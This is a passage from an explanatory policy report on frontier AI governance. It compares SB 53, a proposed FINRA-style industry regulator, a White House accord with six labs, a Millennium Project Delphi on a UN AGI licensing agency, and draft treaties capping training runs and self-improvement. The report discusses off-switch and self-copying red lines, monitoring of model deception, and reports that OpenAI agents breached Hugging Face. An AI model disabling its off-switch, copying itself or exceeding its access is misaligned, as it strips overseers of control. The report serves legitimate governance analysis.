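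According to the report, three early choices will shape the system for years, including which companies to cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. The question of coverage is urgent because some efficient models now fall below the compute threshold. Detail matters because a promise of 200 hours of testing by outsiders is much easier to break than a promise of "appropriate testing." If the state punishes broken promises without setting a minimum level of detail, companies have a reason to promise less.

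The third choice is how to sort incident reports. The office may receive reports of trivial deception alongside reports that point to a flaw in every leading model. It needs staff who can quickly tell these apart and warn other developers without exposing the company that reported the problem.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research and may speed it up dramatically, is harder to prepare for. The danger could develop inside a company long before any release, so most of the documents SB 53 makes public would come too late. The state would have to rely mainly on the confidential summaries of internal use, which the developer also writes.

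### How FINRA gets its powers, money and members

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees securities brokers in the United States. It is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry under the supervision of a government agency, in this case the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) points out that Congress has used the same model for futures trading, electricity grid reliability and horse racing.

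FINRA's power comes from federal law. Most brokers can't do business without joining, so expulsion can put a firm out of business. Members fund FINRA, and its rules are legally binding on them. FINRA inspects members, investigates violations and imposes fines. A member can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC also reviews FINRA's rules and can add to them or delete them.

The board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. If the industry governors vote together, they need to persuade only two public governors to win a 12-vote majority.

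Federal control over this system has grown over time. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, traces it to 1934, when Congress left stock exchanges to govern themselves but gave the SEC reserve powers. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared those powers to a loaded shotgun behind the door. After the exchanges' self-policing proved inadequate, Congress expanded the SEC's authority in 1975 and brought more rules and disciplinary decisions under federal review.

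The constitution also requires government oversight, because Congress can't give a private body coercive power and leave it unsupervised. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, reports that FINRA then changed its rules and that a lower court rejected the same firm's broader challenge in April 2026. A private regulator with more power to hurt companies needs more government review, which reduces the speed that was the reason for making it private.

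### What an AI version would have to copy

Thomas proposed an AI version in April 2026, and Google adopted the idea in June. In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own plan, which Microsoft's Satya Nadella, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk all praised. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar proposal for a body that would report to the SEC. Part of the motive was frustration on both sides with improvised measures such as the Fable 5 directive. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal advocacy group, names Senator Dave McCormick as another backer of the model, which it presents as a middle option between free markets and top-down control.

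Under that version, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first. Once the process had been shown to work, it would become mandatory for any model deployed in the United States, so the body would in effect be issuing licences.

The industry already has a voluntary organisation, the Frontier Model Forum. According to Lawfare, every major frontier lab except Musk's xAI is a member. The Forum lacks compulsory membership, legal authority and a government supervisor, and only a statute could fully supply them. Thomas adds that the law would need to exempt safety coordination from antitrust rules, because competitors who agree to hold back a product might otherwise violate those rules.

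Choosing a supervisor is difficult because the SEC, which has unmatched experience of supervising private regulators, lacks the technical staff and security clearances to assess whether a model could help with a biological attack. Thomas would build a supervisor around CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for evaluating AI models. This supervisor would set the membership threshold, approve the rules, and write a rule itself if the industry failed to produce an adequate one by a deadline. Without that threat, it would be in companies' interest to write one set of rules that barely satisfied the law and never add to them.

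FINRA's inspection methods would carry over less easily. Unlike a broker's records of what it did with clients' money, a developer's records can't fully show what its model might do. Thomas therefore wants examiners to test models, including those meant only for internal use, and to audit training and monitoring. The private body would impose lighter sanctions, such as extra testing, while the supervisor would handle large fines and suspensions.

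Money is a smaller problem. Thomas estimates that a highly qualified AI engineer earns about $1 million a year, which the civil service can't match, and suggests a levy on companies that provide computing power. Anthropic recently spent nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure. A 0.1 percent levy on that spending alone would raise about $40 million a year, enough to pay 40 such engineers. The levy would also make the body less dependent on any one developer.

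Foreign open models are harder to cover, because their developers have no reason to cooperate. Thomas would make the American companies that deploy these models responsible for compliance, and have the supervisor keep a register of models that passed its tests. This would work better for business customers than for individuals, who could still download an unregistered model.

Thomas suggests that, until Congress acts, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, and federal agencies could buy only from companies that follow the agreement's standards. The Trump administration drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation and circulated it internally, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the effort stalled.

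### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a two-page agreement instead. Duball calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, uses its other title, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The second title is misleading because "super intelligence" is just Trump's preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*.

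The agreement calls for four layers of control. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they don't hack into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

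The agreement sets no penalty for companies that break it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors. Duball notes that the list omits the Federal Trade Commission. That agency acts against companies that deceive consumers, so it might have treated a broken public promise as deception.

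The voluntary commitments that companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 give some idea of how well this may work. The companies' public disclosures suggest that they kept those commitments unevenly, and they did especially badly on protecting model parameters from theft. Meta and Nvidia, which both signed the new agreement, had disclosed nothing that counted as keeping that promise.

The table compares the agreement with SB 53 and with the FINRA-style body that Thomas proposes.

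| | SB 53 | Joint Commitment | FINRA-style body |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers disclose | Frameworks and model reports to the public; incidents and internal risks to the state | Reports to a committee of the company's own board | Models and records to the body's examiners |
| Who checks | State officials, without a right to test models | An internal team, an outside auditor and the board committee | The body's examiners, with a federal agency above them |
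| What a breach costs | A lawsuit by the attorney general | Damage to reputation | Extra tests, fines or suspension |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Signed, with no legal force | A proposal |

The Joint Commitment calls for an outside audit, but the company can keep the result private. SB 53 requires companies to publish their promises, with no audit or other check on them. If a signatory published its auditor's findings in the reports California already requires, misrepresenting those findings would violate state law.

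The agreement acknowledges that its measures may eventually belong in law. In October, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, still described it as a voluntary document that charts a path toward self-regulation. Londono considered it a positive step in many ways, but one that left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Legislation does not look close. Duball reports that Trump still opposes it, and that House Speaker Mike Johnson described an earlier congressional report's proposals as "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology.

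### Capture and the conditions for avoiding it

The model's main attractions are industry funding and expertise, which are also the reasons to distrust it. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory organisations but warns against a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that smaller labs have already complained about the unpublished federal framework of August 2026.

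In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy treat regulatory capture as a design problem. They doubt that a public majority on the board is enough to prevent it, because public members' interests can shift over time. Their main remedy is to separate three jobs. Only funders outside the industry would pay for the standards that define "safe" and "tested". Companies would fund shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of serving the public interest would run the tests.

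Their other conditions concern the evaluators' access and the credibility of the findings. Companies would commit money and access together for several years, including access to internal models, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. Rules for handling classified findings would be in place before there were any, because a body with early access to every frontier model would be a prime target for spies. The body would certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring, since a certificate for one version of a model soon goes out of date. It would also reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, because other countries would otherwise have little reason to trust certification by an American industry body.

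The Cato Institute wants to divide the regulator by subject instead. A private body for cyber risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. Either only government could force disclosure, impose sanctions or block a model, or it would have to review a private body's decision to do so before that decision took effect. This arrangement would prevent one private organisation from becoming too powerful, but developers might steer their models towards the most lenient body. To limit that, the institute would have CAISI set a federal minimum standard.

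Nguyen and colleagues worry most about companies influencing their examiners, while Thomas worries at least as much about politicians, because a president can now dismiss the heads of supposedly independent agencies at will. Guarding against one danger can worsen the other, since a supervisor with the power to overrule a board captured by the industry can also bully an honest one. Thomas proposes a board whose members only the board itself can remove. New independent governors would need support from both the industry's representatives and the sitting independent governors. This keeps the president from installing allies, but it also lets the industry veto independent governors who are meant to restrain it.

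The Washington Examiner article proposes a simpler safeguard, letting any compulsory scheme expire after five years unless it has improved security without becoming a cartel for the largest labs. An expiry date would force Congress to review the results, but it would also give companies a reason to wait the scheme out.

### What the developers have asked for

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the published positions of five large developers. Its entry on Microsoft relies mainly on a 2023 paper, so it may not reflect the company's current view.

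| Company | Government's role before release | Audits and disclosure | Other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency tests models and can block one that poses a significant risk of catastrophe | Independent assessors, with random assignment as one option; 15 days to report stolen parameters | No federal override of state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong |
| OpenAI | CAISI becomes the central testing body; no stated position on blocking | Independent audits, public frameworks and incident reports in every state law | State laws serve as a bridge to a national standard |
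| Google | Developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision | Annual audits, at first of whether a company followed its own process | Federal authority over national security |
| Microsoft (2023) | A regulator licenses models and the data centres that train them | Outside testing as part of licensing; annual transparency reports | Advance notice of large training runs |
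| Meta | No review before release; the government gets access to partly trained models | No mention of outside audits | Cooperation between frontier labs and the US government |

Most of the companies accept some outside checking but differ on what it should involve. The audits Google proposes, like those in Illinois, would at first test only whether a company had followed its own process. Anthropic proposes assigning auditors at random so that developers can't pick a lenient one. Anthropic and OpenAI both want whistleblower protection across the industry.

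Meta signed the Joint Commitment, which calls for an external audit, although its policy statement doesn't mention external audits. Mark Zuckerberg has called the agreement "a start", but the audit is voluntary and its results stay inside the company, which is about as much outside checking as a sceptical company could accept.

The clearest conflict is over timing. Hassabis's review could take up to 30 days, while Meta argues that the United States could lose its lead if a release is delayed "even by a month". A voluntary body could begin work without Meta, but it would have no power over the large developer most opposed to its tests. Congress would have to make membership compulsory, as it did for brokers, to bring in every frontier developer.

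## A UN agency to certify national licences: the Millennium Project Delphi

An American regulator, whether a government agency or an industry body, has little power over models that companies build and run abroad. The Millennium Project, a Washington think tank with more than 70 affiliated groups worldwide, has studied a way to regulate such models through the United Nations. Each state would license non-military AGI systems, and a new UN agency would certify the states' licensing procedures.

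To get a licence, a developer would have to prove to its national authority that its system is safe and follows agreed values, and submit its training material to an audit. After granting a licence, the authority would arrange unannounced inspections and monitor the system through auditing software built into it. The UN agency would check that each national procedure met these common requirements.

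The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) is inconsistent about whether the agency would certify a state's licensing procedures or the licences themselves. Certifying every licence would make the agency a second regulator able to block any system, but if it certified only procedures, a lenient national authority could still approve a dangerous system.

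One participant in the study compared the scheme to aviation, where each country licenses and inspects under UN-coordinated rules. Much of the pressure to comply in aviation comes from other states. The United States, for example, restricts flights by airlines from countries whose regulators fall short of international standards. States could similarly keep uncertified AI systems out of their markets. That would hurt a company that wants to sell abroad, but not one that uses its system only internally.

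### The three phases of the study

In the first phase, the Millennium Project collected answers to 22 questions about AGI from 55 experts and prominent figures, including the heads of several AI companies. According to *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023), some gave interviews and others wrote answers, but the researchers took the views of the rest from online statements. In the second phase, a Real-Time Delphi, people rated requirements and models drawn from this material. For the third phase, five authors wrote scenarios that run to 2035 and range from failure to success. These are in peer review, according to the project's overview, *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*.

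The study defines AGI as a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously to solve new problems at least as well as people. A model that outperformed people at most tasks but could not edit its code would therefore need no licence. Jerome Glenn, who runs the Millennium Project, has since used a broader definition. His briefing for former presidents of the UN General Assembly, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), divides AGI into three stages and puts self-rewriting in the second. Some people say the first stage has already arrived, so the choice of definition could decide whether licensing starts now or in several years.

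### Who took part in the Delphi

The Delphi ran from November 15 to December 31, 2023, and 338 people from 65 countries signed in. Of these, 229 answered at least one question. The project's later overview credits the assessment to 335 people, although about a third of those who signed in gave no answers. Some of the 65 countries were probably represented only by people who answered nothing, since the publisher's description of Glenn's book *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) gives 47 countries for the raters.

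The Millennium Project recruited mainly through its own network. It wanted politicians, lawyers, diplomats, futurists and ethicists as well as AI experts, because all of them would help create a global system. The participants included the AI scientist Stuart Russell, a former Chilean energy minister, two science fiction authors, and Glenn and several colleagues. Such a group can say a good deal about what people want from AGI, but many members had no special knowledge of whether a technical safeguard would work.

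Europeans made up 39 percent of the participants and Africans 3 percent. African states hold more than a quarter of the seats in the General Assembly, which would probably have to approve a UN agency.

### Forty-one requirements

Respondents scored each of the 41 requirements out of 10. The Millennium Project ranked the requirements by the share of respondents who gave a 9 or 10, and that share exceeded half for 21 of them. The table shows some of the highest- and lowest-ranked requirements.

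| Requirement | Respondents who scored it 9 or 10 |
|---|---|
| An AGI cannot disable its own off-switch or another AGI's, or prevent human intervention | 75% |
| An AGI must identify itself as AI, never as a person | 74% |
| An AGI must not let unauthorised people or machines operate or change it | 73% |
| The UN agency can address and deter dangerous AGI arms races | 66% |
| An AGI respects Asimov's three laws of robotics | 60% |
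| The developer proves safety in an initial audit | 57% |
| States have AGI licensing procedures (a "trust label") | 39% |
| The agency can intercept chips and regulate electricity use for serious repeat offenders | 38% |
| Software embedded in every AGI allows continuous audits | 29% |
| The agency learns from the verification of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties | 28% |

A low share of top scores doesn't mean that most respondents opposed a requirement. People who gave continuous audits an 8 or a 1 would both count among the 71 percent who didn't give a top score. The published results do not include averages or the spread of scores, which would separate mild approval from rejection.

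Only 39 percent of participants gave a top score to national licensing, on which the whole proposal depends. The term "trust label" may have confused them, since it sounds more like a consumer mark than a legal permit. Four of the six questions about requirements also assumed there would be a UN agency, asking what its design or its certification should include. Participants who didn't want an agency could say so only in the comments or by giving low scores.

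Several popular requirements are goals that nobody knows how to achieve. No established method can guarantee that a highly capable system will never get round its off-switch, and a switch in one data centre does not stop a copy running in another. Asimov's laws, which tell robots not to harm people, to obey them and to protect themselves, come from fiction, and one participant pointed out that Asimov's own stories show how the laws contradict one another. The rule that an AGI must identify itself as AI is more practical because an inspector can ask the system what it is, although people could still remove the safeguard from an open model.

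Participants were more enthusiastic about goals than about specific means. In a single question, 66 percent gave a top score to deterring arms races, but only 38 percent gave one to intercepting chips and 28 percent to learning from arms control, two ways an agency might try to deter such races. The goal was easy to agree on because its wording left out the costs and the loss of sovereignty. The report's executive summary still recommends requirements without giving their scores, and its list for the UN begins with the lessons from arms control, the lowest-scoring requirement.

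### Five global models

Participants also rated how effective five models of global governance would be, on a scale from very low to very high. The published share for each model combines the "high" and "very high" ratings.

| Model | Published share | High or very high | 50/50 | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies, academics and NGOs works with a set of narrow AI systems that carry out governance tasks | 51% | 90 people | 54 | 35 |
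| A UN AGI agency leads, while the UN's telecommunications and development agencies and the World Trade Organization handle some functions | 47% | 85 | 54 | 45 |
| AGI emerges from many developers and nobody owns it, as nobody owns the internet | 45% | 84 | 57 | 46 |
| International supervisors oversee a few computing centres that hold all the most powerful AI chips, and a treaty gives member states equal access | 42% | 75 | 41 | 64 |
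| A UN AI agency has one division for narrow AI, including frontier models, and another for AGI | 41% | 78 | 63 | 49 |

The ranking is weak evidence that any model is better than another. Between 179 and 190 people rated each model. In a random sample of that size (n), a share near 50 percent would have a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n), or just over 7 percentage points. The top three models are within 6 points of one another. The sample was also not random, and the formula does not account for any bias in whom the network recruited or who chose to answer.

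The leading model also had only a narrow majority, with 90 of 179 people, or 50.3 percent. The Millennium Project got 51 percent by adding two rounded percentages. Mindplex's *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session* nevertheless said the study had rated the model most likely to work.

The ranking also depends on whether low ratings count. The pooled chip centres rank fourth by the published share, but 36 percent of respondents rated them low or very low, more than for any other model. On a scale from 1 ("very low") to 5 ("very high"), the chip centres average 3.07 and fall to last place, behind the two-division agency at 3.16. The leading model stays first at 3.43.

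The five models are not true alternatives either. A UN agency could have two divisions and also supervise chip centres. The ownerless AGI is closer to a forecast than a form of governance, and several participants said it would happen anyway. The top-rated model combines a committee with a set of AI tools, so a high rating could reflect approval of either. One supporter liked the tools but wondered how people could monitor millions of developments and exchanges, and compared the job to one person controlling all the world's air traffic.

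### The dispute over pooled chips

Under the chip-centre model, developers could train or run very powerful systems only in supervised centres. Supervisors could see who was using large amounts of computing power and stop a dangerous run. Equal access would give countries without their own advanced chips a reason to join.

One participant objected that anyone with a high-end gaming computer can already build AI systems and will eventually be able to build AGI. Such a computer cannot yet train a frontier model. A training run of 10^26 operations that takes 20,000 chips about 145 days would take one of those chips almost 8,000 years. The objection becomes stronger as training gets more efficient, and it already applies to small models that people can copy and run at home.

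Other objections are harder to answer. Companies would lose much of the profit that pays for their research, and governments would have to hand over capabilities they had developed to gain an edge over rivals. The centres would attract hackers, and a state outside the treaty could keep its own chips. One participant preferred to track chip sales and energy use, which would leave the chips with their owners.

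### Objections to the agency and the replies

Many participants doubted that a UN agency could make sovereign states comply. Some pointed to the UN's record on nuclear proliferation, land mines and greenhouse gases, and one added that AGI would be much harder to inspect than weapons, which inspectors can see. Supporters replied that all countries face the danger, so some form of global governance will be necessary, with national authorities handling enforcement. But states may refuse to build a global system even if it is necessary, and national enforcement does not help when the government itself breaks the rules.

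A more practical reply was to reward cooperation. One participant suggested giving developers who volunteer for monitoring early access to the most advanced chips and research. Another thought that investors and company boards would eventually demand an international certificate, as they do with some technical standards. These incentives could attract commercial developers, but a certificate would be of little use to a government that wants a military advantage.

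Secret development is also a problem, and one participant warned that compulsory registration would drive developers into hiding. The proposal makes this worse by covering only non-military systems. Participants asked how a civilian agency could control armed forces, and one predicted that AGI would probably emerge first from unregulated military research. Another suggested a parallel military programme under the UN Security Council, but the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are permanent members and can veto its decisions.

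The requirement to prove safety drew technical criticism. One participant called "safety" too vague and suggested starting with formal proofs that a system will not cross a few red lines, such as copying itself or advising terrorists on biological weapons. This goal is clearer, but researchers don't know how to produce such a proof for a large language model. Another participant noted that we cannot even prove that other people share our values. A third argued that outsiders can judge an AGI only by its actions, because nobody can interpret its internal states out of context. If so, an audit could not prove that an AGI is safe, though it could find evidence of danger.

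Some objections concerned the side effects of monitoring. One proposal in the Delphi would require users to log how they use an AGI, like an aircraft's flight recorder. Supporters said the logs would help investigators find the causes of accidents, while a critic called them "an open door for privacy violations". Both sides might accept logs that stay with the user until an accident occurs. Developers would also resist giving a UN agency random access to their code, so one participant proposed that national authorities inspect the code and report to the agency.

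Even the off-switch had critics, who warned that an attacker or a careless operator could trigger it and that shutting down a system that runs a hospital could cause deaths. One suggestion was to switch off separate modules instead of the whole system.

The Real-Time Delphi brought out these arguments well, but the published results give only one set of scores, so they do not show whether anyone changed a rating after reading an objection.

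### The panel for the Council of Presidents

The study led to an invitation from the Council of Presidents of the United Nations General Assembly. The council, founded in 1992, consists of former presidents of the assembly (dw2, 2025, *Governance of the transition to AGI*). It is a nonprofit organisation and cannot make decisions for the UN. NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* nevertheless presented the resulting report as a warning from the UN itself.

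Glenn formed and chaired a panel of nine people, including Russell, the Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese policy scholar Lan Xue. It published its report in May 2025 and made five recommendations:

- a special session of the General Assembly on AGI
- a global observatory to track progress and warn states of dangers
- an international system of best practices and certification for secure and trustworthy AGI
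- a UN framework convention on AGI
- a feasibility study for a UN AGI agency

The panel's support does not independently confirm the Delphi. Bengio and Russell had contributed views to the first phase, Russell had also taken part in the Delphi, and another member, Mariana Todorova, wrote one of the scenarios for the third phase.

The panel's position on institutions was more cautious than the Delphi's questions. The panel asked for a study of whether an agency was feasible, a sensible response to participants' doubts about enforcement. But it still wanted certification to cover alignment with human values and the absence of deception, which auditors have no reliable way to test.

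In the Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence*, Glenn answers people who think such an agreement is impossible by pointing to the Cold War, when many people thought a nuclear world war was inevitable but shared fear of an uncontrolled arms race led to agreements. The example shows that rivals can cooperate when they are frightened enough. But governments had seen what nuclear weapons did in 1945, whereas they still disagree about how dangerous AGI would be.

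### The UN's response

The panel submitted its report to the president of the General Assembly. According to Glenn's *AGI Governance and the United Nations* (2025), former presidents also discussed it at a dinner for the new president, Annalena Baerbock. A year after publication, Glenn's briefing still listed a request for a special session and a resolution to begin the feasibility study as "for discussion".

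The UN has instead followed a separate, more modest plan. In September 2024 the Secretary-General's advisory body published *Governing AI for Humanity*, which recommended a scientific panel but left open whether to create an international AI agency. The General Assembly created a panel in August 2025. It has 40 experts who serve three-year terms, according to AFP's *UN establishes expert panel to guide global governance of AI* (2025). It assesses evidence and cannot certify or license anything. The United States opposed even this panel, according to Fair Observer's *The UN's New AI Panel* (2026).

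Bengio, who helps lead the scientific panel, regretted that it had no working group on AGI. In a comment quoted in Glenn's briefing, he said that most members worried more about current harms and inequality, and that some resisted discussing loss of control. The panel has since moved closer to the subject with a September 2026 brief on the OpenAI agents that breached Hugging Face. In *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, Borenstein (2026) summarised the panel's warning as a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm.

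That month, 128 of the 194 speakers in the General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, up from five speakers four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of frontier AI. But President Trump told the assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control AI, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council against letting dialogue drift toward global governance.

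American opposition matters more here than it would for most UN agencies, because many leading developers are American. Other states could bar uncertified American models from their markets, but would then lose access to some of the most capable systems.

In November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to agree by next year on a framework for managing AI risks. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that he wants independent, credible oversight to support it. Guterres is about to leave office, so his successor will have to pursue the plan. One candidate for the post wants AI regulated much as nuclear weapons are, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

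Two days after the summit, a General Assembly committee voted on a Russian draft resolution that would only affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI in development. It passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, as EconoTimes reported in *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU all objected. The vote is only indirect evidence of support for an agency, since Canada, Australia and New Zealand called their objections mainly procedural and the EU complained that the draft pre-empted another UN process. Still, an agency with inspectors would require far more of states than this resolution.

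A UN agency would also have few procedures to certify at first, because neither the United States nor the EU yet requires a licence for a frontier model. To address this, one idea in Glenn's briefing is for the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, to draft a model licensing law that any country could adopt without waiting for a UN vote.

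## A binding agreement between states and the means to verify it

The few countries with frontier AI developers could also sign a treaty with one another without waiting for a new UN agency, but each government would need a way to tell whether the others were complying.

### What states would promise

Proposed agreements fall into four groups, which differ in what they forbid.

| Commitment | What states would forbid | What would show a breach |
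|---|---|---|
| Red lines | Particular abilities or uses, such as a model copying itself without approval | A test or an incident |
| A limit on training runs | Runs above a set number of operations | Computing records or an inspection |
| A limit on self-improvement | AI doing more than a set amount of the research behind its successors | An audit of the developer's research |
| A halt to superintelligence | Large training runs and research that lead towards AI far more capable than people | Any of the above, or testimony from researchers |

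A diplomatic campaign for AI red lines has been under way since September 2025, when the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on a set by the end of 2026. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) reports that more than 27 heads of state and government signed a call in September for AI to remain under human control. The statement welcomes that call but still asks governments to open negotiations on common thresholds and an authority to verify them.

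Limits on AI self-improvement gained support in 2026. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. Brakel (2026), who directs policy at the think tank Future of Life Institute, goes further in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*. Brakel wants countries to press companies for limits now and to pay for verification technology that a later US-China deal could use.

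Developers could also adopt common limits voluntarily, as OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, supports limits but objects that voluntary ones reward whoever ignores them. Fauchet also asks who would measure the limits and who would monitor compliance, questions that states would have to settle in a treaty too.

### One proposal, clause by clause

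Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. An earlier draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, comes with a warning that its drafters are not well versed in international law.

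The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. A small council can change the rules quickly as the technology changes, but most member states would follow rules they had no vote on.

The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The upper limit is a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model and below the roughly 4 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. People could keep using existing models.

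Nobody could keep chips outside a monitored facility if their combined computing power exceeded that of 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025). If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 16 of them would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations.

States would also restrict research that makes general AI more capable or undermines verification, though the agreement would still allow narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they consider it necessary here because better algorithms reduce the computing power a given ability requires. They assume a threefold reduction each year, so an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would fit under the 10^24 limit in just over four years. At the sixfold annual reduction that Ho and colleagues estimated, it would take about two and a half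 years.

States outside the agreement would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If any state or group were found working towards superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then escalate to other means of disrupting the project. This escalation is the most dangerous part of the proposal, because a nuclear-armed state might treat it as an attack.

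The restrictions would start when the agreement took effect, without waiting for a test result or an accident. Scher and colleagues favor this because nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, and because once such a model exists, states have to control its use as well as its training. The restrictions could end when researchers had a multi-year record of solving problems in aligning AI with human intentions and agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. States would also need strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to develop the technology. Scher and colleagues think meeting these conditions could take decades.

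The research clause would face an obstacle in the United States, where a treaty cannot override the Constitution. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms, though not its parameters, and that a system for classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint on speech. The limits on training runs and chips may therefore be easier to defend in court than the limits on publishing.

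Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would mean giving up beneficial AI, imposing costs on industry and risking leaks of sensitive information. They also acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to monitor researchers and data centres. They reply that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power in far fewer hands. That reply persuades only readers who expect superintelligence soon, since someone who thinks it is a century away would see little benefit from the surveillance.

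People who accept the danger may still disagree about how long a halt should last. A few years might be enough if AI systems could do the safety research. Scher and colleagues call it irresponsible to bet on this, because early systems may be neither able nor willing to solve the problem. Newer evidence makes the bet look somewhat better. A report from the Institute for Progress (IFP) describes an open-ended safety project in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97 percent improvement, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers given similar time. However, people could measure progress on that problem, which may not be possible with superintelligence.

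The same proposal includes a gradual version that starts with transparency and confidence-building measures. This matters because Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for the full agreement does not exist. They also estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months.

### Defining self-improvement

A treaty that pauses recursive self-improvement would need to define it, and there is no agreed definition. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI describes it as AI development accelerated by AI, and sees early signs of it in today's systems. A ban on everything that fits this description would stop programmers at AI companies from using coding assistants. Lorica asks whether a ban would apply to a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or to one that runs experiments and selects the best results.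 If the treaty doesn't answer such questions, companies cannot know what is legal and inspectors cannot prove a breach.

IFP agrees that "pacing" is vague and suggests replacing it with a conditional rule. Governments would identify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that exceeded a threshold would have incentives to move staff and computing power to safety research or to putting existing AI to use. The advocacy group ARI (2026) would begin by collecting the necessary data through confidential quarterly reports, in which large developers would state how far they have automated their research, using figures an auditor can check. Developers would also have to report any major change within four business days.

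A treaty could then regulate particular activities without defining self-improvement at all. For example, it could forbid AI agents from starting a training run above 10^23 operations without written approval from a named person, which inspectors could check. But the rule would miss smaller experiments that might matter just as much, and the named person could approve every request without reading it. The lack of a definition is a good argument against a ban that consists of one broad phrase, but a weaker one against rules for specific activities. Someone would still have to work out which activities are dangerous, and IFP considers both the automation and its risks understudied.

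### What each check can show

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Most proposals combine four kinds of check because no single kind covers everything.

| Check | What it can show | What it cannot show alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Who made, bought and holds advanced chips | What the chips are doing |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether the declared chips are there and, with technical access, whether they are training a model | Activity at sites the inspectors don't know about |
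| Reports on computing use | How many operations a developer says it used, and for what | Whether the report is true and complete |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What researchers are working on, including work that needs few chips | Exact amounts of computing power |

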